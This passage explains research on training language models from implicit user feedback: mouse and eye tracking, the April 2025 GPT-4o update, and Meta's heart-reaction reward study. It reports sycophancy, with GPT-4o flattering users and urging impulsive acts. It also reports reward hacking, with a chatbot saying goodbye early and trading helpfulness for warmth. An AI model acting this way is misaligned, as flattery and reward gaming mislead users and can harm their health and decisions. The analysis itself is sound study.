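Most users neither complain nor praise, so researchers have also looked for signals in how people read. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) paid 59 online workers to ask AI models about topics they wanted to learn about. A website recorded each worker's mouse position about ten times a second and used a webcam to estimate where they were looking. In 695 tasks, the workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred.

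A model that used only the text of the question and answers predicted these preferences correctly 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A simpler program that used mouse and eye movements, along with the lengths of the question and answers, was correct 64% of the time. People tended to read further into the answer they liked and spend longer on it. Mouse movements were most useful for long answers because people had to move the mouse to the text to scroll.

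The 64% accuracy is probably a little too high because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the cases they later used for testing. When they used every measurement, accuracy was 61%.

They then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. GPT-4.1-mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy of predictions | Average gain in score |
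|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Mouse movements and lengths | 63% | 0.35 |
| Eye movements and lengths | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, eyes and lengths | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated preferences | – | 0.11 |

The mouse data nearly tripled the gain from the text-based model, although 0.35 points out of 10 is still small. The last row is the most puzzling, because the mouse program had learned to predict the workers' stated preferences, yet training on its predictions worked better than training on the preferences themselves. So the extra gain can't come simply from knowing more accurately what the workers preferred. Chang and colleagues think it came from the program's confidence ratings, which let the training method give more weight to clear cases. They used a different method for the stated preferences, which had no such ratings, so the results don't fairly compare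 tracking mouse movements with asking workers directly.

This is one of the few studies in which the researchers knew what people preferred, because the workers told them. But the workers had to ask at least three questions and spend at least 90 seconds on each topic. Someone at home has no such requirements, and may move the mouse down a long answer because they are reading with interest or because they are searching for the one sentence they need.

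### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A thumbs-up is clearer evidence of what a user wants than a mouse movement is, but it can still be a poor guide to what they would want on reflection.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

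The GPT-4o update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted in Willison's *2nd May 2025* (2025), OpenAI says this signal is often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". But it believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admits that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

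Suppose the tremor patient tells ChatGPT that he has decided to stop taking his blood pressure tablets because he blames them for his shaking hand. If ChatGPT praises him for taking charge of his health, he might well give the reply a thumbs-up that evening. That rating would stay the same even if his blood pressure rose dangerously over the next month.

OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The update also included changes to memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company offered this explanation as an early assessment, within about a week of the release. Nobody outside OpenAI can test the effect of the thumbs-up reward by retraining the model without it.

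Positive evaluations from users in trials also persuaded OpenAI to release the update, even though some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If people like flattery when they first see it, a trial that measures their immediate reactions will probably miss the problem that the training created.

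### Rewarding a model for hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta varied the weight of a reward for approval, which gives a clearer picture of what such a reward can do. They used the heart reactions people can leave on messages from Meta's AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. They trained a model on a million examples to predict which messages would get one, then used its predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

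The experiment compared three versions of a chatbot whose training differed only in the weight of the heart reward. Each user was randomly assigned to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

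The reward led users to give more hearts, but hearts are so rare that a 28% rise means about 1,280 per million messages instead of 1,000. The paper says the method raised hearts by up to 28% while maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with the 16% fall in helpfulness for the version with that 28% rise. People seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right, and both versions with the heart reward also scored lower on safety.

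The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also began saying goodbye before users had finished their conversations. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have received one. The model that predicted hearts learned this pattern, and so did the chatbot trained on its predictions. When one user typed gibberish several times, the chatbot kept wishing them a good day and saying goodbye. Both versions with the heart reward also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

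The farewells probably account for little of the increase in hearts. In the version with the strongest reward, the share of messages containing "bye" rose by about two percentage points. If the additional farewells had received hearts at twice the average rate, they would have raised the total number of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase presumably came from the warmer tone. The biggest increases were in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where warmth may be part of what people want.

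Han and colleagues describe hearts as a practical stand-in for satisfaction and don't claim to know whether users were satisfied. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. That may only mean that enthusiastic people both give hearts and come back. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so a friendly wrong answer could receive a high reward.

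The researchers suggest counting the heart reward only when an answer also scores well for helpfulness. This would probably prevent most of the unwanted farewells. But the helpfulness score comes from a model trained on the judgments of paid annotators, who didn't need the answers themselves.
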